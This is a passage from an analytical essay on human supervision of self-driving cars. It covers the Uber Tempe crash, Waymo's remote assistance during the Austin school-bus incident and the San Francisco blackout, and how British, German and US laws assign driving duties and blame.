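The software had over five seconds to predict the pedestrian's path, but a design choice wasted most of that time. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it treated the woman as a new object several times, usually a stationary one. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them and the company's own training covered them.

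Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so when the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and let the operator take control. It gave her no alert during that second, although she was the main emergency response. If the software's permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, it sounded an alarm, her first warning of the emergency, and began to slow the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

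NTSB thought an attentive driver could have prevented the death. The car was coming out of a curve when the software first detected the pedestrian, and drivers in a curve tend not to look beyond their own lane. But by 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on a straight, lit stretch of road and the pedestrian was in view ahead. NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, the average takeover time in highly urgent conditions was 2.25 seconds. A typical attentive driver would therefore have had a reasonable chance of preventing the death, but little time to spare.

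The operator was not paying attention. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had kept her eyes down for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction.

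About nineteen minutes before the crash, the software warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to a prompt in reasonable time, but the software didn't alert her to the pedestrian until it was too late. Although this one takeover doesn't establish how she would have handled an urgent one, it shows the difference between responding to a prompt and watching for a hazard.

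The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That description may be too generous, because Mackworth's participants lost concentration while trying to watch, whereas the operator had started a television show. The Tempe crash is therefore weaker evidence about the natural limits of vigilance than people often suppose. It more clearly shows how a company can rely on human supervision without making sure that it happens.

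### What Uber left to one person

Uber's operators had to watch the road and the software, keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. The operator in the crash had completed three weeks of training, including practice with motorised pedestrian dummies. She had driven the test route 73 times with the software engaged and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Her record gave no sign of a problem, but investigators found no indication that, before the crash, Uber had reviewed the best evidence, the video of her driving.

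Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company checked video from the cars' inward-facing cameras and identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Yet supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a possible violation.

Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while a colleague in the passenger seat took notes on a laptop. The company then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the driver, who sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A colleague in the passenger seat might have spotted the pedestrian, and would probably have noticed the television show.

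The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It allowed up to ten hours of driving time and required a break after at most 4.5 hours, nine times Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective watching.

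### Watching the driver, and backing her up

Uber changed most of this when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift with a break after two, and cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph. A new camera system chimed and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera began to address the failures of oversight, but it had no results showing how many lapses they prevented.

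A camera of this kind would probably have exposed the Tempe operator's behaviour on her first offence. But it can miss a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else, as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without taking in the numbers. The chime shortens lapses that could otherwise go on unnoticed, so it helps most when drivers look away and less when their minds wander.

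Owners of ordinary cars have no three-week course, shift limit or supervisor, so the car has to keep them attentive. NHTSA made this a central issue in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla recalled more than two million US cars in December 2023, after the regulator found that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts.

NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, after identifying at least thirteen fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. At the same time, it opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed. In October 2025 it began a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla feature that still requires the driver to watch the road, after reports that cars using it had run red lights or entered the wrong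 lane. The Autopilot case matters for human-in-the-loop requirements generally because NHTSA treated inattention as something a manufacturer should expect and design for, and did not accept an instruction to pay attention as a sufficient safeguard.

A better-supported way to combine a driver with software is to have the software monitor the driving. With automatic emergency braking, the person drives, which keeps her attention on the road, and the software intervenes only if she fails to respond to an imminent collision. Boredom doesn't affect the software, and the driver can still respond if it misses a hazard.

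The Tempe car came from the factory with such a system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't handle competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. In the simulations, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. Without any action by the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

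Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. An ordinary assistance feature might well have saved the pedestrian when a trained supervisor didn't. Uber faced a technical choice, and it later solved the radar problem and left Volvo's system on.

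This is also why "driver assistance" is too broad a category to judge for safety. Emergency braking backs up a person who is driving. A feature that steers and brakes continuously makes driving more comfortable and may catch some of the driver's mistakes, but it also requires her to supervise it, which people do badly. Evidence that one helps doesn't show that the other does, even when a manufacturer sells them together.

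### Robotaxis with and without a person aboard

If supervision from the driver's seat is so unreliable, a car may be safer with nobody there. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, claimed in February 2026 that its cars had 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. If that is right, a car can drive itself safely in those cities, and requiring a person at the wheel could do little to make it safer.

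The figure needs caution because it comes from the company and depends on a suitable benchmark. An average for human drivers may include roads, weather and speeds that the taxis avoid. Serious-injury crashes are also rare, even over a long distance. If human drivers would have had 30 such crashes in the same conditions and the taxis had 3, the reduction would be 90 percent, but with so few crashes, a standard 95 percent interval for the true reduction would run from about 71 to 98 percent. Chance alone wouldn't overturn the result in this example, but a poorly chosen benchmark could change it by more than chance would.

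Waymo's claim compares software with ordinary drivers, so it also doesn't show how its cars perform with a supervisor compared with without one. Companies tend to use safety drivers when their software is new or when they enter an unfamiliar city, and remove them once they trust the software. A supervised fleet could therefore crash more often than an unsupervised one because its software is less mature, even if the supervisors prevent many crashes. If it crashed less often, that might be because it tested at lower speeds.

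The number of crashes in Uber's test fleet is weak evidence of how safely the software drove under trained supervisors. Between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the Tempe crash, the fleet had 37 crashes and incidents while the software was driving. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, the test car was the striking vehicle in two, and a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary test car in the other two. The list doesn't include crashes that operators prevented, and without the distance driven, it can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

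The operator intervened in one of those two cases, steering away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane and hitting a parked car. The intervention may have prevented a much worse collision, or the software may have been about to avoid both vehicles. To find out whether people in the driver's seat make a fleet safer, a company would have to simulate what the software would have done without interventions like this one, then count both the crashes its supervisors caused and those they prevented.

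## Remote assistance for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks in the US still employ staff in offices, sometimes thousands of miles away, to help a vehicle when its software is uncertain what to do. These remote assistants don't have to watch the road for hours in case something goes wrong, because the car contacts them. But this works only if the car detects that it needs help and an assistant is free to answer.

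### One request, step by step

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how their remote staff work. All seven companies replied. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the specialists who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Motional's letter gives the clearest example of a request.

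A Motional car reaches a crowded pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. It stops and sends an agent in Las Vegas its view of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as making two lane changes to get round a blockage instead of waiting for it to clear. The car then checks the suggested path against its current sensor data and doesn't go if something is in the way. If the agent can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional can send someone to it.

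Waymo's cars also send requests while they are moving, sometimes even when the software has enough confidence to continue without an answer. Waymo told Markey that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent replies. Requests range from whether a passenger has left a mess to how to get round an obstacle, and agents may answer only the types they have passed a test for. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to take the next request from any car. A more senior team, all in the US, handles collisions and speaks to the police.

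The agent can therefore keep the car from proceeding only when it waits for her answer. If the car keeps driving and works out the answer by itself, she has no effect on the trip.

The agent has time to look when the car has stopped, as with the empty bag, but she can give little help in a sudden emergency. Parr, Harvey and colleagues, human-factors researchers writing in 2024, think a remote operator is unlikely to be able to do anything useful in the first moments after a collision. Remote assistance can't replace emergency braking, and Waymo doesn't present it as a replacement.

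Remote assistance also can't correct an error that the software makes with confidence. If the software mistakes a flooded road for a wet one, it won't request help, and no assistant will look. A company could have staff watch the cars' cameras constantly to catch such errors, but that would bring back the vigilance problem, with each person now watching several cars.

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested this kind of monitoring. They asked 24 people to watch recorded video from three, five, seven or nine simulated driverless cars and to call a remote operator when a car was stuck. The participants mostly followed the cars' messages. They called an operator 92 percent of the time when a car requested help, and left the car alone 94 percent of the time when it didn't. This is efficient if the messages are right, but it suggests that monitors may add little independent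 judgment.

The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, whether or not it needed them (the correlation was 0.83). More than half of their unnecessary interventions came while a car was picking up or dropping off passengers. Each car normally displayed an amber border after ten seconds at a standstill. Bogg and Birrell expected participants to miss more problems without the border, but participants intervened more often, apparently because the border had reassured them that the software had detected the stop. These were short simulated trials with no real passengers, but they show that remote workers can intervene unnecessarily as well as too slowly.

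### Advice and remote driving

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff never drive a vehicle remotely. The seventh, Tesla, lets operators take direct control as a last resort, but only once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Operators can also nudge a car forwards or backwards. Tesla allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a colleague or the emergency services to reach it.

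Waymo has a similar tool. If a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo counts this as assistance, and said in February that nobody had used it outside training. It differs less from a Tesla nudge than the companies suggest.

The distinction matters more at higher speeds because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the person. A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and her steering also reaches the car late. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about 6 metres at 45 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph, so Tesla's speed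 limit removes much of the danger. The same delay hardly matters when a stationary car needs advice.

The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's staff.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way latency | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 7¾ hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
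| Motional | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given | About 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | No | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | Not given |

Markey's office treats the spread in latency as a serious risk, and notes that no research or federal standard has established how much delay is safe for remote assistance. The lack of a standard is a fair complaint, but the extra tenth of a second from Waymo's overseas centres is probably less of a worry than the time agents take to respond. Waymo says a complete exchange takes "a matter of seconds", and most of that must be the time an agent needs to become available, look and decide. A cyclist can arrive in those seconds wherever the agent is. The protection against outdated advice is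 the car's own check before it moves, which all seven companies said their cars make.

### How much do the cars rely on people?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. Half of the assistants worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The fleet has since grown to over 3,800 cars, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*.

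None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility argued that companies count sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. That suggests its software has got better at handling these obstacles, but a smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer remote interactions overall.

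Waymo's staffing limits how much human help its cars can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, while the cars make more than 400,000 trips and drive more than 4 million miles. If every assistant were busy every second, the average trip would receive at most about 106 seconds of human attention, or 11 seconds per mile. That is too little for people to be secretly driving the cars from an office. But it is enough for seven 15-second answers per trip, so the limit doesn't show that help is rare.

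Waymo reasonably objects to publishing the raw number of requests, since many of them have no effect. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, and that figure would avoid the problem. Together with the number of times the software rejected an agent's advice, it would show fairly well how much the humans contribute. Waymo also declined, citing confidentiality, to describe crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had had none.

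In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026), a critic of the industry, wrote that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. But he objected that nobody outside the companies can tell how good a backup they are. Two incidents from the winter of 2025–26 give some evidence of how well they work.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, signals that require drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

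The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Three human drivers had already passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed while the request was open. An agent answered "No". The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind the car followed, but there was no collision.

The software correctly detected the problem, stopped the car, and referred the decision to a remote agent with the authority to make it, but the agent's answer undid that response. It was daytime and the weather was clear. Only the agent's judgment failed, and the NTSB has not yet explained why. She may have done no worse than an ordinary motorist, since five human drivers also broke the law at that bus, but she did worse than the software she was there to improve on.

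The case led Markey's office to ask whether the agent held a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had shown her an outdated picture. She was in Novi, Michigan, where she would normally hold a US licence, unlike Waymo's overseas staff, who hold Philippine ones. The typical delay from Waymo's American centres is 150 milliseconds. Unless something unusual happened that morning, neither a foreign licence nor a delay is likely to explain her answer. She also didn't need to know any traffic law to answer the question, only to recognise flashing lights on a bus. There may still be good security reasons to keep this work in the US, but the Austin case isn't a safety reason to do so.

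Markey's office also asked the more important question of why the car followed unsafe advice. The companies say their software rejects dangerous suggestions. Waymo gave Markey the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. A check like that works when the advice conflicts with something the sensors can detect. But a car sends a question when its own evidence is weak, which is also when it has the least basis for rejecting the answer. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact that the software had not established with confidence. Given that fact, the road ahead may well have registered as clear and legal.

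The case is part of a longer series: Austin's school district has documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to update their software. NHTSA later began reviewing whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. It is still unclear how much of the problem came from the software and how much from the people advising it, because the NTSB's investigation is still open and its preliminary account describes a remote agent's answer only in the 12 January case.

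### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, according to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. This worked for most of the day, and the company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. At some of them, though, the software requested confirmation from a remote assistant before the car crossed, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small. As the blackout continued into the evening, the requests arrived faster than the assistants could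 answer them. According to the filing, a car that had requested confirmation waited until somebody replied.

Cars stopped at junctions and in the middle of them. One resident told Fortune that he counted five Waymos crowding the junction outside his flat, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to collect him. Waymo suspended the service that evening and restarted it on Sunday afternoon.

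The people trying to clear the streets also had trouble reaching Waymo. The city's emergency department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's transport agency, SFMTA, counted three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but cautioned that its records were incomplete.

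### How a queue builds

A simple calculation shows how an assistance centre can go from comfortable to overwhelmed. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 agents are on duty and each answer takes 15 seconds. Each agent can handle four requests a minute, so the centre's capacity is

$$\mu = 70 \times \frac{60}{15} = 280 \text{ requests per minute}$$

If requests arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per minute and $\lambda$ is greater than $\mu$, then after $t$ minutes the number waiting is

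$$Q(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

At 350 requests a minute, the queue grows by 70 every minute. After ten minutes, 700 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait two and a half minutes for an answer. If the questions are harder and take a minute each, capacity falls to 70 a minute, and a queue forms whenever requests exceed that rate.

On an ordinary day, one agent for every 43 cars may be enough, because cars need help at different times and for different reasons. A blackout causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once. A car waiting for help can also block the one behind it, which may then need help too. A regulator can therefore learn very little about how a company would cope in an emergency from the number of staff it needs on an average Saturday.

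The illustration doesn't explain what happened in San Francisco, though. Spread evenly over the eleven hours, the 7,000 crossings would come to about 11 a minute. Even if half of them fell in a single hour and every one required an answer, agents would have received 58 requests a minute, far below 280. At that rate, each answer would have had to take more than 72 seconds to overwhelm 70 agents.

That is possible, since a dark and crowded junction is hard to judge from a screen. Cars may also have sent several requests each, the 7,000 excludes cars that never got across, and the figure of 70 agents dates from two months later. But perhaps only some of the agents on duty were certified for this type of request, or the system assigned the work badly.

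Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspected that Waymo was managing its queue of requests for remote help poorly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that he has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and he warns that poor queue management can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam means freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats every request as a separate problem. Smith presented this as speculation, and Waymo's public explanation, that a spike in requests caused a backlog, is too general to confirm it or rule it out.

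### Can the cars manage without advice?

The companies' main defence is that their vehicles drive safely whether or not anyone answers. If a specialist fails to respond to an Aurora truck, the truck should pull off the freeway by itself. Zoox and Waymo told Markey that their cars can also find somewhere to pull over if they lose contact with staff.

This answers the fear that a slow connection will cause a crash, but it is a weaker answer to the problem in San Francisco, where cars could avoid hitting things but couldn't get out of the way. Smith argues that this difference affects how engineers should classify the car. If a vehicle keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition while it waits for help, it is at Level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car needs a person to finish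 the job. He has spent four years urging SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. How much a stopped car disrupts everyone else depends heavily on the road it stops on.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. In his view, Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

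Koopman usefully distinguishes the software from the operation, but the two are connected. The software was cautious because its designers assumed a person would be available to confirm its choice, and the company then enlarged the fleet until that assumption failed. Testing one car at a dark junction would not have revealed the problem.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, argues that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote staff. She expects driverless cars to cope in normal conditions but struggle in unusual ones. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), she predicts traffic jams in Washington "unlike anything we've ever seen", because the city has so many motorcades,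 protests and sudden road closures. Waymo replied that it had prepared by driving more than 300,000 miles there with a trained driver at the wheel.

Miles driven with a trained driver aboard should improve how the software handles a motorcade. But they can't show how remote staff would cope if one motorcade stopped fifty driverless cars at once, because a driver in the car doesn't have to wait for remote staff to reply.

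Waymo responded to the blackout mainly by reducing its cars' dependence on people. It gave them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, with fewer requests for confirmation. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also said that it could add assistants when demand rises and that their location "had no implications" for the blackout, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A city supervisor found it hard to believe that relying on operators in the Philippines would make no difference in an emergency. The evidence so far supports Waymo on this point, since an agent in Arizona can be just as busy. But the company hasn't shown in another emergency on the same scale that it can add assistants in time.

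### Standards for remote staff

Some standards for this work already exist. In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for remote assistance that distinguishes advice from driving and covers training and how to respond to a request. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo in 2025 and confirmed that it complied with this best practice. Zoox says it follows California's training rule for remote staff. The British Standards Institution has published guides to the technical and human sides of remote operation. Some jurisdictions also include remote supervisors in their laws.

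Markey's office wants federal benchmarks for remote assistance, arguing that staff should generally hold a US driving licence and that companies should set evidence-based limits on latency. These requirements are appealing partly because they are easy to check. However, an agent with a US licence and a fast connection could have given the same wrong answer in Austin, and 70 such agents could have faced the same backlog in San Francisco.

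Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley more directly address what failed in the blackout. They want companies and local officials to plan together for lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and roads full of stranded vehicles. A regulator could put this into practice by requiring a company to show how many requests it can answer at once, and to stop sending out cars once waiting times pass a set limit. Koopman's criticism suggests that such a limit would have ended Waymo's service earlier that Saturday.

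Accuracy needs a separate test. Waymo says it samples its agents' work, retrains them every six months and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. It also measures how long they take, which could encourage them to hurry. A regulator could ask for the error rate on each type of question, which the company could measure by mixing in recorded scenes whose answers it already knows. The company could also require a second agent to agree before the car moves, which would probably catch some wrong answers but double the staff time for each request. In the illustration above, the centre could handle only 140 questions a minute if every question needed two agents, so a company would have to reserve the second check for questions where a wrong answer could kill someone, such as whether a school bus is loading children.

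## Legal duties and blame when a vehicle drives itself

If a remote assistant's wrong answer sends an empty car illegally past a school bus, the police have no driver to fine. Traffic law has always given duties to the person behind the wheel and punished drivers who neglect them. When software takes over the driving, lawmakers can require somebody to stay in the vehicle and keep those duties, or transfer the duties to a company and allow the vehicle to operate without a driver.

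### Britain's self-driving test

Britain has chosen to transfer legal duties away from the driver, at least on paper. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law in May 2024, allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car's motion and that nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

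A manufacturer therefore can't make up for weak software by putting an alert driver behind the wheel. A car that needs her, even rarely, fails the test. Canada's directive on automated decisions responds to high stakes by requiring a person, whereas the British Act responds by requiring a car that is safe without one. A remote assistant who gives guidance after a car has stopped probably doesn't make it fail, because she isn't watching in order to step in immediately.

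The government must also publish safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average for all human drivers, which includes people who are drunk or distracted. Officials assess each car for the places and circumstances in which it will drive itself, so the same car could pass for motorways but fail for crowded high streets. The authorisation must specify those places and circumstances.

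The Act separates cars that need a "user-in-charge", someone in a position to take control, from cars that don't. The table compares both with the supervised taxis that already run in London.

| Arrangement | What the person in the car must do | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised taxi | Watch the road and be ready to intervene | The driver |
| Authorised car with a user-in-charge | Take over when the car demands it | A designated company, which must keep the car up to the self-driving test |
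| Authorised car without a user-in-charge | Nothing: she is a passenger | The designated company, and a licensed operator that must detect and respond to problems |

### The handover in British law

A user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, so she is not liable if it runs a red light while she reads. The immunity doesn't cover being drunk or unlicensed, and she is still responsible for tolls and for where she leaves the car parked. She loses the immunity if she deliberately interferes with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

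The car may issue a "transition demand" that the user take control within a set period. The government must require, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the user can perceive the demand, that the car keeps driving safely in the meantime, and that it copes safely if the user never responds. SAE International's Level 3 does not guarantee the last of these.

The Act requires the period to be long enough for the driver to prepare to take control and then take it, but doesn't set a number of seconds. This gives regulators a basis for allowing drivers time to understand the traffic around them. Once the period ends, she is liable like any other driver, even if she hasn't touched the wheel, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response.

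A late handover doesn't automatically pass the blame to her either. Suppose the car swerves towards a cyclist and she grabs the wheel half a second before the collision. She keeps her immunity for what the car did, as long as she then drove as well as a careful and competent driver would have. A Tesla owner whose Autopilot disengages just before a crash would not have this protection, because a driver using Autopilot has to watch the road throughout.

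The user-in-charge must prove that she had that status at the time. She would probably need the car's records, which the company is likely to hold. So her protection will depend partly on how the government uses its power to make companies collect and share data.

### London's supervised taxis

The self-driving test, the immunity and the operator licences were not yet in force in June 2026. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. It can't authorise any car until its safety principles take effect, and it was consulting on a draft of them until 9 September 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

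Since 15 May 2026, one part of the Act has let the government grant permits for automated passenger services, including trials with nobody at the wheel. In London, Transport for London (TfL) must consent to each permit. But Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve used an older route instead of a permit when they launched the city's first robotaxi service on 3 September. TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives.

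The law is only part of the reason for having a driver, although Popa calls the reason legal rather than technical. During a demonstration two days before the launch, the operator briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben. Wayve's head of business development said this was why the company starts with safety operators, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. At that point no company had begun the approval process for a fully driverless service in London, although Waymo hoped to carry passengers without a driver by the end of the year.

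These London drivers do a Level 2 driver's task for a whole working shift. They have the same difficulty staying alert, and they are as legally responsible as if they were steering. This arrangement is simple for the police and the courts, but it is also the one in which a driver is most likely to be blamed for an error that began in the software.

The British government is trying to prevent private owners from misunderstanding their role. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a car to British users unless the government has listed or authorised it as self-driving. Simmons & Simmons note that the restriction applies to driver-assistance systems "however advanced". A clear name removes one reason for drivers to think they needn't pay attention, though it won't keep them attentive.

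### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany changed its road traffic law in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The law requires a human "technical supervisor", who can work remotely, instead of a driver. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it can propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to assess and approve. The supervisor can also switch off the automated driving, and must contact the passengers if the vehicle puts itself in a minimal risk condition.

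She approves or rejects the manoeuvre the vehicle proposes and can switch off the self-driving system during the rest of the trip, but the law doesn't expect her to watch every vehicle continuously. Her job is more realistic than the London driver's because she usually has a specific question to answer about a stationary vehicle.

The British Act makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems, but does not itself require that one person hold particular powers. An advantage of the German approach is that a court can identify who approved a manoeuvre. This could be unfair to that person if her employer gives her too many vehicles, because she could be blamed for hurrying an approval when the company caused the queue. Germany reduces her financial exposure by requiring the vehicle's keeper to carry liability insurance that covers her.

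### Laws that keep a person aboard

In 2023 California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a trained safety operator on board autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, supported the bills because a fully loaded truck can kill many people if its software fails, and because driverless trucks would take their members' jobs.

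Newsom replied that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the authority to regulate these trucks. Even after the vetoes, the department's rules still barred driverless trucks of that weight from California's roads. In April 2025 the department proposed to allow them in stages, starting with tests that have a safety driver aboard. Companies that develop autonomous trucks argue that software doesn't get tired or distracted, and that a permanent operator would remove much of the economic reason to automate.

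California's bills apply to vehicles above a set weight, so they regulate according to how severe a crash could be. A truck's weight justifies requiring very reliable software, but not relying heavily on a supervisor, who has to spot hazards earlier because a truck takes longer to stop, and who may spend hours on a motorway where almost nothing happens. Newsom's reply also omits that a regulator's authority to keep unsafe trucks off the road helps only if the regulator uses it. Requiring a safety driver during testing, until evidence shows that the truck no longer needs one, is easier to defend than requiring a permanent operator or granting an immediate exemption.

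New York has also been reluctant to remove the driver. Its testing law, first passed in 2017, requires a licensed person in the vehicle. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month.

The unions' argument about jobs doesn't depend on whether a human makes the vehicle safer. Drivers' unions have protested outside the London offices of Wayve and Waymo, and the city's mayor wants a cap on robotaxi numbers, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. An executive at Freenow, which is testing Baidu robotaxis in London, suggests that some drivers could move into remote operations or servicing. Waymo has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars, and at that ratio remote work could replace only a small share of the driving jobs. A legislature could reasonably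 protect drivers' incomes, but if it presents a job-protection rule as a safety rule, it may credit drivers with preventing crashes that they can't prevent.

Passengers may also want a person on board for reasons other than driving. London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) warns that the vehicles on trial are not wheelchair accessible, and that the proposed services would have no driver to help older or disabled people get in safely. The committee also heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill. An attendant could help in all these cases without watching the road. A regulator that wants this help should therefore require an attendant, or a vehicle and an emergency service that meet the same needs, instead of seeking it indirectly by requiring a licensed driver.

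### Blame after the Tempe crash

M.C. Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, describes a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as a "moral crumple zone". She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She argued that public accounts focused on the last people to touch the controls and paid too little attention to the machines and organisations that had shaped what those people could do.

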